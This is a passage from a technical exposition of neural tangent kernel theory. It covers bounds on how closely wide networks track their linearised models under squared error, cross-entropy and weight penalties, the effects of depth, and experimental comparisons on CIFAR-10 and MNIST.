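- The activation has a bounded, Lipschitz derivative. This includes tanh but not ReLU, although many of the paper's experiments use ReLU.
- The limiting kernel matrix on the training inputs has a positive smallest eigenvalue λ_min. Jacot and colleagues proved this for inputs of length 1 when the activation is not a polynomial.
- Training minimises squared error by gradient flow, or by gradient descent with a step size below 2/(λ_min + λ_max).

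Now fix a test input x of length at most 1. Theorem 2.1 says that if the network is wide enough, then

|f(x;θ_t) − f_lin(x;θ̄_t)| ≤ C/√m at all times t,

with probability as close to 1 as desired over the random initialisation. The constant C does not depend on the width or the time. The drift stays of order one, and the kernel matrix changes by at most order 1/√m. Theorem H.1, the precise version for gradient flow, makes C proportional to R₀², where R₀ is an upper bound on the length of the initial residual that holds with high probability.

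Each step of gradient descent multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size. Limiting η to values below 2/(λ_min + λ_max) ensures that each step shrinks every error to at most 1 − ηλ_min times its previous size. At the limit, the error along the λ_max eigenvector overshoots zero by the same fraction that remains along the λ_min eigenvector.

The theorem also holds for the more common parameterisation, in which the weights start with variance of order 1/m and the sums have no scaling factor. Gradients are then larger by a factor of order √m, and the step size has to be smaller by a factor of m. The drift is of order 1/√m instead of order 1, but the prediction gap is still of the same order.

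### The proof at a test input

The proof first bounds the change in the kernel. Near θ₀, the Jacobian has norm at most K and Lipschitz constant at most K/√m, for some constant K. (The paper's Lemma 2, which covers the parameterisation with the factors 1/√m, omits the 1/√m from the Lipschitz constant, but the kernel bound does not follow without it.) A first-exit argument like the one for Theorem 5.1 then shows that the drift is at most 3KR₀/λ_min and that the kernel matrix changes by at most 6K³R₀/(λ_min√m).

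Let λ = σ_min² be the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel matrix K₀, which is close to λ_min in a wide network. As before, k_t(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and the training inputs. Suppose that, at all times,

‖K_t − K₀‖ ≤ κ and ‖k_t(x) − k₀(x)‖ ≤ κ_x,

with κ ≤ λ/2. Both κ and κ_x are of order 1/√m. The smallest eigenvalue of K_t never falls below λ/2, so ‖r_t‖ ≤ e^{−λt/2}‖r₀‖, and the integral of ‖r_t‖ over all time is at most 2‖r₀‖/λ.

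The network's prediction at x changes at the rate k_t(x)ᵀr_t, and the linearised model's at the rate k₀(x)ᵀr̄_t. Write G_t(x) for the difference between the two predictions. Subtracting the rates gives

dG_t(x)/dt = (k_t(x) − k₀(x))ᵀ r_t + k₀(x)ᵀ (r_t − r̄_t).

The change in the kernel at x therefore contributes at most 2κ_x‖r₀‖/λ to the gap.

As before, the difference e_t = r̄_t − r_t between the two models' training outputs obeys

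de_t/dt = −K₀e_t + (K_t − K₀)r_t.

Over the whole of training, the term (K_t − K₀)r_t creates differences of total size at most 2κ‖r₀‖/λ. Each of them decays at a rate of at least λ, so the integral of ‖e_t‖ is at most 2κ‖r₀‖/λ². Adding the two contributions,

|G_t(x)| ≤ 2κ_x‖r₀‖/λ + 2κ‖k₀(x)‖‖r₀‖/λ².

Everything on the right except κ and κ_x stays of order one as the width grows, so the gap is of order 1/√m. Lee and colleagues group the terms slightly differently and bound e_t with Grönwall's inequality, a standard tool for comparing solutions of differential equations. Their bound on ‖e_t‖ is proportional to κt·e^{−(λ−κ)t}, so the difference can grow at first but must then decay to zero.

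Exponential decay is essential here. If the errors decayed slowly or not at all, even a tiny change in the kernel could eventually have a large effect.

### Comparison with bounding the path separation

The kernel argument needs no second derivative, only a kernel that changes little, so it also works for ReLU. Replacing K₀ by the limiting kernel turns it into a comparison with the infinite-width predictor. But it gives no information about the parameters or the Taylor remainder, and its dependence on the conditioning is worse. If we bound the kernel's change through the Jacobian, the last term above is of order

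σ_max² L_n ‖∇f(x;θ₀)‖ ‖r₀‖²/σ_min⁵,

the same powers as in Theorem 5.1. The parameter-based calculation for two-layer networks had no σ_max and only σ_min³ in the denominator.

An exact solution recovers part of this loss. (This calculation is not in the papers.) Let w = K₀⁻¹k₀(x). These are the weights that the linearised model uses to turn changes in its training outputs into a change at x. Integrating the equation for e_t and substituting the result gives

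G_t(x) = ∫ [k_s(x) − k₀(x) − (K_s − K₀)w]ᵀ r_s ds + wᵀe_t,

with s running from 0 to t. The last term vanishes at the end of training. The final gap therefore depends only on the part of the kernel's change at x that the weights w fail to reproduce from its change on the training inputs. At a training input they reproduce it exactly, and the final gap is zero. The formula thus keeps the cancellation that the basic inequality ignores.

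In the one-parameter model at x = 2, the change in the kernel at x contributes 0.107 to the final difference, and the difference of residuals contributes −0.067. They sum to the actual gap of 0.04. Adding their absolute values gives 0.173, which is more than the 0.11 from the two brackets of the basic inequality.

Since ‖w‖ is at most ‖∇f(x;θ₀)‖/σ_min, the formula also yields the bound

|G_t(x)| ≤ (2κ_x + 2.5κ‖w‖)‖r₀‖/λ.

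This improves the dependence on conditioning to σ_max/σ_min⁴, which is still worse than the parameter-based bound by a factor of σ_max/σ_min.

### What the order notation hides

The 1/√m rate holds for a fixed dataset, depth, test input and failure probability. The constant C depends on all four and can be very large.

**Number of examples and smallest eigenvalue.** K is at least of order √n, because Lee and colleagues bound a norm that adds up the squared gradients of all n examples. R₀ also grows as √n. With these growth rates, the proof gives a gap bound of order at least (n/λ)³/√m, so the width needed for a given accuracy grows at least as (n/λ)⁶. For n = 1,000 and λ = 0.1, that factor is 10²⁴, before multiplying by any other constants. The explicit two-layer bound for tanh requires a width of order (n/λ)³.

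The eigenvalue λ falls as the dataset grows. The closest two of n random points in p dimensions are typically about n^{−2/p} apart. With a smooth activation, their gradients differ by an amount of the same order, so λ is at most of order n^{−4/p}.

**Depth.** K depends on the number of layers in a way that Lee and colleagues do not work out.

A smaller failure probability requires a larger R₀ and a larger minimum width. Part of the width requirement comes from a theorem that the initial kernel converges to its limit. That theorem gives no rate of convergence, so one cannot calculate a sufficient width from the result.

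For normally distributed weights and two or more hidden layers, K must grow with the width m at least as fast as √(ln m), although Lee and colleagues state that it does not depend on the width. The largest of m standard normal output weights is about √(2 ln m), and changing only the incoming weights of the unit with that output weight changes the gradient at a rate of order √(ln m)/√m. The proof therefore gives the rate 1/√m only up to a logarithmic factor. Real training moves all the units a little instead of one unit a lot, so the actual gap need not contain this factor.

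### One test input or all of them

Theorem H.1 applies to a test input chosen before the initial parameters are drawn, so it does not guarantee that a single draw keeps the gap small at every input. For example, suppose the gap is √m on a randomly placed interval of length 1/m and zero elsewhere. At any fixed input, the gap is zero with probability 1 − 1/m, but the largest gap grows with the width m and the mean squared gap is always 1.

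Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) argue in *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates* that the kernel predictor's test error carries over to the network only if the approximation is uniform over inputs, and that two earlier papers overlooked this. Strictly, a bound on the mean squared gap between the two predictors is enough, since the test error is itself an average. Theorem 5.1 gives such a bound. A guarantee for each fixed input implies that most inputs have a small gap for most initialisations, but it does not bound the mean squared gap.

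For smooth two-layer networks, a uniform bound takes little extra work. The explicit tanh bound in the previous section already holds for all inputs of length at most 1, because it uses the largest possible second derivative. A uniform bound is harder to prove for ReLU networks, because which neurons are close to their kinks depends on the input.

Li and colleagues prove a uniform result for fully connected ReLU networks with any fixed number of layers. They use a paired initialisation. If the width exceeds a polynomial in the number of examples, 1/λ and other quantities, the kernel stays within

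C·m^{−1/12}·√(ln m)

of its infinite-width limit, at all training times and for all pairs of inputs of limited size. Applying this at time zero as well shows that the kernel also stays within twice that distance of its own initial value. The proof above then gives a uniform bound on the prediction gap, too.

*On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (November 2026) uses this result to derive its rate of m^{−1/24}√(ln m) for the difference between two-layer ReLU networks and the infinite-width predictor. Suppose that the labels are at most B in size, the limiting kernel is at most M, and the finite kernel stays within Δ of it. If Δ is at most 1 and at most λ/(2n), with λ now the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix, the difference between the predictions is at most

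ΔB·[4(1 + M)n²/λ² + n/λ]

at all times and for all inputs of limited size. The factor n²/λ² is missing from the final rate, because the proof gives up half of the exponent 1/12 to absorb it.

The proof requires an extremely wide network. Just making Δ smaller than λ/(2n) requires a width of order (n/λ)²⁴, so multiplying n/λ by 10 multiplies this width by 10²⁴. For random inputs in p dimensions with a bounded density, the paper proves that 1/λ is at most of order n^{8/p}, up to logarithms and the failure probability. In eight dimensions, n/λ could therefore be of order n², in which case the required width would grow at least as n⁴⁸. These exponents come from the method of proof, and nobody has shown that real ReLU networks need widths close to these.

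### Why the second derivative shrinks in general networks

Liu and colleagues prove that the tangent kernel is exactly constant only if the model is linear in its parameters. They also prove that if the model's second derivative with respect to its parameters has norm at most ε within a distance R of θ₀, the kernel changes by at most order εR there.

For deep fully connected networks, they attribute the small second derivative to how the output depends on each hidden unit. In a layer of m units, the output's derivatives with respect to the units form a vector. Its Euclidean length, which stays of order one, controls the size of the gradient, while its largest entry controls the second derivative. When many units share the influence on the output, each entry is only about 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors.

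*Transition to Linearity of General Neural Networks with Directed Acyclic Graph Architecture* (Zhu, Liu and Belkin, 2022) extends this to any network whose connections form no loops. (Libin Zhu, the first author, is not the author of the Lean proofs.) The network need not have regular layers, and some units can have far more incoming connections than others. The paper defines the width m as the smallest number of incoming connections of any unit after the first layer.

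Consider a unit with m_k incoming connections, whose input before the activation is

z_k = (1/√m_k) Σ_i w_i σ(z_i).

Its second derivative with respect to the parameters of the earlier units is

(1/√m_k) Σ_i w_i [σ'(z_i)·D²z_i + σ''(z_i)·∇z_i∇z_iᵀ].

The terms with D²z_i pass on the curvature of the earlier units. Because the weights w_i have random signs, the sum of m_k such matrices is typically only about √m_k times as large as one of them. Dividing by √m_k leaves the curvature about as large as it was in the earlier units.

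The terms with ∇z_i∇z_iᵀ create new curvature. In a wide, fully connected layer, the gradients ∇z_i point mostly in different directions, so their contributions do not concentrate in any one direction. The sum stays of order one, up to logarithmic factors, and dividing by √m_k makes it small. Terms that mix w_i with the earlier parameters shrink for the same reason.

Zhu and colleagues make this rigorous with a probability bound for sums of fixed matrices with normal random coefficients. The number of incoming connections cancels in their bound, so a unit with very many connections does no harm. The bound does contain the logarithm of the number of parameters, so they require that no unit has more connections than some fixed power of m. With L layers after the input, they find that the second derivative within any fixed distance R of θ₀ is, with high probability, at most of order

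(ln m + R)^{L²}/√m.

The bound requires smooth activations, and the exponent L² makes it very weak for deep networks. For L = 3, (ln m)⁹/√m is about 18 million at a width of one million, and it falls below 1 only when the width reaches about 10³⁴.

In practice the kernel changes far less. Zhu and colleagues randomly removed half the weights of a three-layer DenseNet, in which each layer also receives the outputs of all earlier layers. They trained it on ten images from two classes of CIFAR-10, at widths m from 2 to 4,096. The relative change in the kernel fell roughly as 1/√m. Lee and colleagues measured a faster decrease, roughly 1/m, in fully connected networks.

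Several changes to the architecture or scaling destroy near-linearity:

- **A nonlinear output.** As the two-layer case showed, applying a nonlinear function to the output adds curvature that does not shrink with width.
- **A narrow layer.** Suppose that everything passes through a single unit z, so that the output is g(z;θ₂) and z depends on earlier parameters θ₁. The mixed second derivative is the product of the gradient of ∂g/∂z in θ₂ and the gradient of z in θ₁. Both stay of order one, even if the unit z is linear. A few narrow units among many wide ones do much less harm, because each has only a small effect on the output.
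- **Dividing the output by m instead of √m.** As the criterion of Chizat and colleagues showed, even an infinitely wide network may then stay nonlinear. Its gradient shrinks as 1/√m, so the parameters have to move a distance of order √m to fit the data.

The result also holds for networks with shared weights, such as convolutional networks, and for networks with connections that skip layers. But a small second derivative bounds only the Taylor remainder. Bounding the prediction gap also requires the tangent kernel's smallest eigenvalue to be positive. For general graphs, Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound on this eigenvalue only for a single training example.

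A network can stay close to its linear approximation even though its hidden layers change. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) found in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* that as the width grows, the change in each hidden unit's activation vanishes, but the Euclidean norm of all the changes together does not.

### What happens at large depth

Lee and colleagues keep the depth fixed while the width grows. St-Arnaud and colleagues also let the depth grow, studying infinitely wide ReLU networks with inputs on a sphere. When the kernel is scaled so that K(x,x) = 1, its matrix on a fixed dataset approaches a constant, invertible matrix as the depth increases. In the limit of infinite depth, the trained predictor fits the training data but gives the same output for every new input.

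A short calculation shows why. Assume no biases, and weights scaled so that activations keep the same average size from layer to layer. Each ReLU layer reduces a small angle φ between two inputs to about φ − φ²/(3π). For a starting angle φ and L layers, adding up the layers' contributions gives a normalised kernel of about

[(L + a)⁴ − a⁴]/[4L(L + a)³], where a = 3π/φ.

For inputs 0.1 radians apart, a is about 94. The kernel is about 0.86 at 10 layers, 0.47 at 94 layers and 0.27 at 1,000 layers. In the limit of infinite depth, it is ¼ for every pair of distinct inputs, however similar.

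The kernel matrix then has ones on the diagonal and ¼ everywhere else, so its smallest eigenvalue is ¾. At a new input, all n kernel values are also ¼. If the initial output is zero, the fully trained model predicts

n/(n + 3) × (the average training target)

at every new input. Large depth therefore makes the eigenvalue condition easier to satisfy, but the predictor that the network approximates becomes useless.

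St-Arnaud and colleagues show that one can avoid this collapse by letting the depth grow slowly with the size of the dataset and choosing a suitable stopping time. The formula above suggests why slow growth helps. Two inputs still count as similar under the kernel if L is much smaller than 3π/φ, and a larger dataset usually contains examples closer to any new input. Their result doesn't require the data to have a probability density, so it also covers inputs drawn from a fixed, finite pool.

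Their analysis also needs the width to grow much faster than the depth. Hanin and Nica, and also Seleznova and Kutyniok, had already found that the initial kernel varies enormously from one random draw to another in finite networks whose depth is large relative to their width. This variation undermines Lee and colleagues' proof, which relies on the initial kernel being close to its limit to guarantee a positive smallest eigenvalue. It does not by itself create a prediction gap, because the network and its linearised model start with the same kernel.

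## Cross-entropy loss and weight decay

Most of the bounds so far assume squared error, which is smallest at finite outputs. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy instead. For two classes with labels y = ±1, the output z gives class +1 the probability s(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z}), and the loss on one example is ln(1 + e^{−yz}). This loss keeps falling as yz grows, so the training loss has no finite minimiser if the model can classify every training example correctly with an arbitrarily large margin. A linearised model with an invertible kernel matrix can do this because it can produce any outputs on the training set.

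### Why the drift has no limit

Consider a linear model with a single training example of class +1 and slope 1. Its output starts at zero and obeys dz/dt = 1 − s(z), which has the solution

z + e^z = t + 1.

The output therefore grows roughly as ln t, and the error 1 − s(z) shrinks only as 1/t. The squared-error proofs used the exponential decay of the error to bound how far the parameters drift. With cross-entropy, the integral of the error grows as ln t, and the parameters never stop moving.

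The prediction gap can then grow without limit too. One example is the scaled one-parameter model α(e^{θx} − 1) with α = 100, trained on x = 1 with label +1. If its output at x = 1 is v, its output at x = 2 is 2v + v²/α. Solving the equations for this model and its linear approximation gives the following values at x = 2.

| Time | Network's output | Linearised model's output | Difference in output | Difference in probability |
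|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.46 | 4.35 | 0.11 | 0.0013 |
| 1,000 | 14.53 | 13.80 | 0.73 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100,000 | 24.81 | 23.03 | 1.78 | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ |

With squared error and a target of 1, the final difference would be 0.01. Under cross-entropy, the difference grows roughly as (ln t)²/α, so a larger α delays the growth but doesn't stop it.

The tangent kernel of this model also grows without limit. In *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, Yu, Tian and Chen (2025) proved that when fully connected and residual networks are trained with cross-entropy, the kernel on the training inputs does not converge to its infinite-width limit uniformly over all times. The kernel may still converge up to any fixed time, because a wider network can stay close to the limit for longer.

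Lee and colleagues had already seen the effect on outputs in 2019. They found that the linearised model's error becomes much worse late in training if the two models separate before their outputs start growing steadily. In tanh networks trained on two classes of CIFAR-10, this happened in the narrower networks, while wider ones separated later. But a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 2,048 units, trained with cross-entropy on 50,000 MNIST images, stayed close to its linearised model throughout training.

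### Bounds for a limited time

Theorem 2.2 of Chizat and colleagues covers any loss with a Lipschitz gradient, convex or not. If the initial output is zero and α is large, then up to any fixed time T, the drift and the difference in training outputs are of order 1/α, and the path separation is of order 1/α². The constants depend exponentially on T.

To see where the exponential comes from, write ℓ for the loss as a function of the n training outputs, ℓ₀ for its initial value and M for the Lipschitz constant of its gradient. The drift is at most √(Tℓ₀)/α, as for squared error. The difference e_t between the two models' training outputs changes for two reasons: their kernels differ, and so do their loss gradients. This gives

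d‖e_t‖/dt ≤ C₁/α + C₂‖e_t‖, with C₂ = Mσ_max².

Grönwall's inequality turns this into

‖e_T‖ ≤ (C₁/(αC₂)) · (e^{C₂T} − 1).

The exponential comes from the term C₂‖e_t‖, which replaces the term −K₀e_t from the squared-error proof and allows the difference to grow faster as it gets larger. With M = ½, σ_max = 1 and T = 100, the exponential factor is about 5 × 10²¹.

Non-convex losses can really cause exponential growth, since two models that start on either side of a maximum of the loss move apart. For convex losses such as cross-entropy, however, the exponential can be avoided by comparing parameters instead of outputs. (This calculation is not in the papers.) Let δ_t = θ_t − θ̄_t, let B_t be the change in the Jacobian, and let g_t and g̃_t be the loss gradients at the outputs of the network and of the linearised model, both with parameters θ_t. Then

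dδ_t/dt = −J₀ᵀH_tJ₀δ_t − (1/α)B_tᵀg_t − (1/α)J₀ᵀ(g_t − g̃_t),

where H_t is an average of the loss's second derivative. Convexity means that H_t has no negative eigenvalues, so the first term can only shrink the separation. Bounding the other two terms through the drift, and using the basic inequality, limits the prediction gap at x to

[½L(x)T + ‖∇f(x;θ₀)‖ · L_n · (0.95√M·T^{3/2} + ¼Mσ_max·T²)] · ℓ₀/α.

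With M = ½, α = 1000, T = 100 and all other constants equal to 1, the bound is about 2. This is still weak, but it grows only as T².

Theorem 2.4 of Chizat and colleagues gives a bound for all times, but it requires a strongly convex loss, whose second derivative stays above some positive constant. Two-class cross-entropy is convex but does not meet this condition. Its second derivative is s(1 − s), where s is the sigmoid of the output z, and it falls from ¼ at z = 0 to 0.00005 at z = 10, approaching zero as z grows.

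### Penalising the distance from the starting point

One way to limit the drift is to add a penalty (β/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss. Gradient flow never increases the total, which starts at ℓ₀ because the penalty is zero at θ₀. If the loss is never negative, the penalty alone can therefore never exceed ℓ₀, and

‖θ_t − θ₀‖ ≤ √(2ℓ₀/β)

at all times. This holds for networks of any width and for the linearised model as well. In the single-example problem above with β = 0.01, the bound is 11.8, while the parameter actually stops at about 3.36, where the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.966.

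For squared error with this penalty, Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, proved that a wide network stays close to its linearised model. Several earlier papers had used the penalty and simply assumed this. The linearised model's final prediction is

f(x;θ₀) + k₀(x)ᵀ(K₀ + βI)⁻¹r₀.

It corrects a pattern of errors with eigenvalue λ by the fraction λ/(λ + β), so patterns with eigenvalues far below β are barely corrected. For inputs of length at most 1, the prediction gap is of order (log m)^c/√m at all times, where m is the width and c depends on the architecture. When β > 0, the result doesn't require the kernel matrix to be invertible.

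The usual proof fails here because the training error no longer goes to zero. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues instead follow the gradient of the whole objective, including the penalty. The objective's second derivative is

Σ_i (f(x_i;θ) − y_i)·∇²f(x_i;θ) + JᵀJ + βI.

The first sum can have negative eigenvalues, but only of size at most order (log m)^c/√m. JᵀJ has none, so in a wide enough network every eigenvalue of the total is at least β/2. The gradient then shrinks at least as fast as e^{−βt/2}, and integrating the speed bounds the drift by 2‖J₀ᵀr₀‖/β. For small β this bound is weaker than the one from the total loss (‖r₀‖/√β for squared error), but the exponential decay also implies that training converges.

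Ordinary weight decay uses the penalty (β/2)‖θ‖², which pulls the parameters towards zero. The argument from the total loss then fails, because the penalty is already large at the start. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, if we ignore the data, weight decay multiplies every parameter by e^{−βt}. If the initial output is f₀, the network's output becomes e^{−2βt}f₀, while the linearised model's becomes (2e^{−βt} − 1)f₀. Over time, the network's output goes to zero and the linearised model's goes to −f₀, whatever the width. The network's kernel also shrinks to zero. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues cite a result by Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari that, with the data included, gradient flow with weight decay brings the output of an infinitely wide network to zero everywhere.

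### The classification theorem

Theorem 3.1 of Plenk and colleagues extends the result to cross-entropy and other losses. With high probability over the initialisation, the prediction gap is at most of order (log m)^c/√m at all times and for all inputs in a bounded set, where m is the width (n in their paper). The assumptions on the loss depend on whether training includes the penalty on the distance from θ₀.

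With the weight decay penalty, the loss must be convex and its gradient with respect to the outputs must be bounded. Cross-entropy meets both conditions for any targets, including ordinary one-hot targets, which give the correct class probability 1. Its gradient on each example is the difference between two probability vectors, so its length is at most √2.

Convexity matters because a penalised non-convex loss can have several minima. Plenk and colleagues give an example with one training point, a target probability of ½ and squared error between probabilities as the loss. With their penalty strength, β = 0.01, and a kernel value of 1, training ends near 3.7 if the output starts slightly above 4.82, and near 0.8 if it starts slightly below. Near this threshold, a tiny change in the kernel can make the network and its linearised model converge to different minima.

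Without the penalty, the loss needs a positive definite second derivative. In addition, there must be constants μ > 0 and K₂ with

2μ(ℓ − inf ℓ) ≤ ‖∇ℓ‖² ≤ 2K₂(ℓ − inf ℓ)

at all outputs where the loss is no higher than a bound on its initial value. The left-hand inequality ensures that the gradient stays large enough to reduce the remaining loss at an exponential rate. One-hot targets violate it: for large z the loss is about e^{−z} and its squared slope is about e^{−2z}, so their ratio gives no positive μ. Targets that give every class some probability satisfy it. Label smoothing produces such targets, for example 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0, and the best output is then ln 9 ≈ 2.2 instead of infinity.

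| Training with cross-entropy | Covered at all times? |
|---|---|
| One-hot targets, no penalty | No |
| Smoothed targets, no penalty | Yes |
| One-hot targets, penalty on distance from θ₀ | Yes |
| One-hot targets, ordinary weight decay | No |

The constants in these bounds can be enormous. For smoothed targets, Plenk and colleagues' lower bound on μ is ½e^{−ℓ₀/p}, where p is the smallest target probability. With 16 examples, two classes, zero initial outputs and p = 0.1, this is about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁹. Their bound on the drift is proportional to 1/μ, so the width that the proof requires grows at least as 1/μ². Real training should behave far better, because the bound on μ allows for the case where a single example accounts for the entire loss.

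With the penalty, their bound on the gap grows as 1/β³ for small β. Bounding the drift by √(2ℓ₀/β) improves this to 1/β². The width sufficient for a given accuracy then grows as 1/β⁴ instead of 1/β⁶, up to logarithmic factors.

Plenk and colleagues also trained a four-layer network to separate odd from even MNIST digits. With one-hot targets, its kernel diverged. With label smoothing, the kernel converged, but only after moving noticeably. With β = 0.01, the kernel stayed almost constant, even at fairly small widths. They tracked the kernel at three inputs, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't measure the prediction gap.

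### The proof without a penalty

Theorem E.2 gives the (log m)^c/√m rate for the case without a penalty. Its proof first shows that the loss approaches its minimum exponentially fast, which bounds the drift and therefore the Taylor remainder. What remains is the difference caused by the path separation. On the training inputs this is e_t = J₀(θ_t − θ̄_t), which obeys

de_t/dt = −J₀Δ_t − K₀H_te_t,

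where Δ_t is of order (log m)^c/√m. K₀ and H_t are both positive definite, but their product need not be symmetric, so K₀H_te_t can temporarily increase the ordinary length of e_t. The proof avoids this problem by measuring e_t with e_tᵀK₀⁻¹e_t. In the derivative of this quantity, K₀⁻¹ cancels K₀ and leaves −2e_tᵀH_te_t, which is always negative. The difference therefore stays of the same order as Δ_t.

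For test inputs, Plenk and colleagues remark only that the bound follows by integrating the corresponding equation. But their bound on Δ_t does not shrink with time, so direct integration gives a bound that grows in proportion to t. Splitting θ_t − θ̄_t into two parts avoids this growth. The part within the span of the training gradients has length at most ‖e_t‖/σ_min. Outside that span, only the term B_tᵀg_t moves the parameters, and it decays exponentially because the loss gradient g_t does. Both parts are therefore of order (log m)^c/√m at all times, and so is the difference between the two models' predictions at every test input.

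With more than two classes, the softmax function turns the outputs into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Adding the same number to every output doesn't change the probabilities, so the loss's matrix of second derivatives with respect to the outputs has a zero eigenvalue. Plenk and colleagues therefore compare outputs after subtracting their mean over the classes. This is enough to bound the difference in probabilities.

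This does not contradict Liu and colleagues' result on nonlinear outputs, because Plenk and colleagues treat softmax as part of the loss and linearise only the outputs before it. Applying softmax to the linearised outputs approximates the network's probabilities, although those probabilities are not nearly linear in the parameters.

### Raw outputs and class probabilities

For two classes, the slope of s(z) is at most ¼, so a gap of ε in the raw outputs changes the probability by at most ε/4. With several classes, the corresponding factor for Euclidean distances is ½. A small gap in raw outputs therefore always means a small gap in probabilities, but the converse is false:

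| Raw outputs of the two models | Difference in output | Probabilities of class +1 | Difference in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 10 | 10 | 0.999999998 and 0.99995 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.525 and 0.475 | 0.05 |

The outputs in the second pair differ much less than those in the first, but the probabilities differ about 1,100 times as much, and the two models predict different classes. Two models can also have very different losses when their probabilities are nearly equal. If the true class for the first pair is −1, the losses are about 20 and 10.

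In the one-parameter model, the probabilities at x = 2 converged even though the outputs moved apart, because both outputs grew in the same direction. This need not happen at every test input. For example, when f(x;θ) = xθ − ½(x − 1)θ² is trained on x = 1 with label +1, the network and its linearised model have the same parameters at all times, as in the earlier examples of this form. But at x = 2, the network outputs 2θ − ½θ² and the linearised model outputs 2θ. By time 408, θ has reached 6, so the network outputs −6 and gives class +1 a probability of 0.0025, while the linearised model outputs 12 and gives it a probability of 0.999994. With a scale factor of α = 100, the two models would predict the same class at x = 2 until about time e⁴⁰⁰, far beyond any real training run.

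## Measured gaps in image networks and fine-tuned language models

Most of the bounds so far are informative only for networks far wider than any in use, so finding the size of the prediction gap in practice requires experiments. Some experiments measure it directly by comparing outputs on test inputs, but many report only each model's accuracy. The difference in accuracy gives only a lower bound on how often two classifiers disagree. If one is right on 90% of the test examples and the other on 60%, they must disagree on at least 30%. If both are right on 90%, they could agree everywhere or disagree on as many as 20%.

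### Wide networks and small training sets

Lee and colleagues made some of the first direct measurements of this gap in 2019. Their main example is a fully connected ReLU network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units, which they trained with squared error on 256 CIFAR-10 images of horses and planes. It has about 23 million parameters, or 90,000 per training image. They trained it by full-batch gradient descent, with steps small enough to approximate gradient flow, and calculated the linearised model's path from its exact solution.

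They compared individual outputs, individual weights and average losses. They also computed the root-mean-square difference between the two models' outputs on test images, which is a direct measurement of the prediction gap. The two models agreed closely throughout training. A convolutional tanh network with 512 channels per layer behaved similarly when they trained it on 128 images with momentum. (Channels play the role of units in a convolutional network.)

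Lee and colleagues measured how the final root-mean-square difference changes with network width and training set size. With 128 training examples, the difference fell as width grew in fully connected networks of depth 1 to 16, convolutional networks of depth 1 to 32, and two small residual networks, whose connections can skip layers. When they increased the training set of the fully connected networks from 32 to 4,096 examples, the difference grew. This agrees with the general bound, which also loosens as data are added. A wider network can offset the effect, but close agreement on 256 images is a poor guide to how the same network would behave on 50,000.

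In their largest experiment, they directly trained both a wide residual network with 1,024 channels in every layer and its linearised model on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, using squared error, momentum and mini-batches of 8 images. The two models' loss and accuracy curves matched well, and so did their outputs on a random selection of training and test images. This is weaker evidence than the experiment on 256 images, because it doesn't include the average output difference over the test set. Outputs could differ more on images outside the small sample, and the curves compare only losses and accuracies.

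Lee and colleagues also measured how much the weights and the tangent kernel change during training. They trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers of width m on 128 MNIST images for 131,072 steps. The change relative to initial size fell as 1/√m for the first and last weight matrices and as 1/m for the middle ones. Both rates are consistent with the parameters moving a distance that stays of order one as m grows. In their parameterisation, a middle matrix has m² entries of order one, so its Euclidean norm is about m, while the norms of the first and last matrices grow as √m.

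The relative change in the kernel fell nearly as 1/m, faster than the 1/√m that their theorem guarantees. The likely reason is the cancellation between random output weights found in the earlier calculation for two-layer networks. If the prediction gap also follows the faster rate, halving a measured network's gap takes twice the width, rather than the four times needed at the proved rate.

### Linearised image networks with much lower accuracy

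Chizat and colleagues obtained a very different result on CIFAR-10 in the same year. They first trained VGG-11, an 11-layer convolutional network, with its initial output subtracted and the result multiplied by a scale factor α ranging from 1 to 10⁷. Test accuracy dropped substantially as α grew and then levelled off, as expected if the network was approaching its linearised model.

They next widened VGG-11 by a factor of 8 and a ResNet (a residual network) by a factor of 7. They trained each network both in the standard way and with α = 10⁷, using cross-entropy loss. To check that the scaled networks were in the linear regime, they measured the share of ReLU units that were active on the same test images before and after training, which averaged 100%. That doesn't by itself prove linearity, since a deep ReLU network still multiplies the weights of different layers together even if no unit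 switches on or off. But at α = 10⁷ the weights hardly move, so those products hardly change.

| Network | Linearised, training accuracy | Linearised, test accuracy | Standard, training accuracy | Standard, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, 8 times wider | 61.0% | 61.7% | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| ResNet, 7 times wider | 55.0% | 56.7% | 99.4% | 91.0% |

The experiment compares only accuracies, but the gaps between them imply that the standard and linearised versions of VGG-11 disagree on at least 28% of the test images, and those of the ResNet on at least 34%.

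This seems to contradict the close agreement that Lee and colleagues found on the same images with their wide residual network. Width does not explain the difference. An ordinary VGG-11 has 64 to 512 channels per layer, so the widened one has 512 to 4,096, which is comparable to the residual network's 1,024 throughout.

The learning rate is a better candidate. Lee and colleagues used a rate of 1.0, which at width 1,024 corresponds to about 0.001 in the more common parameterisation. Chizat and colleagues trained their standard networks with 0.01. The comparison is rough because the losses also differ. But the largest step size for which Lee and colleagues' theorem holds is inversely proportional to the width, so a rate ten times larger, in layers up to four times as wide, could easily take a network out of the linear regime.

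Lee and colleagues linearised the network they were training, with no extra scaling, and tested whether the two stayed close. Chizat and colleagues used a huge scale factor α to produce a linearised model, and compared it with a network at the ordinary scale that they had tuned for accuracy. They also chose the learning rates separately, 0.01 for the standard networks and 1.0 for the linearised ones. Their experiment therefore shows that accurate networks of this kind are not in the linear regime, though other wide networks could be, a distinction they also draw.

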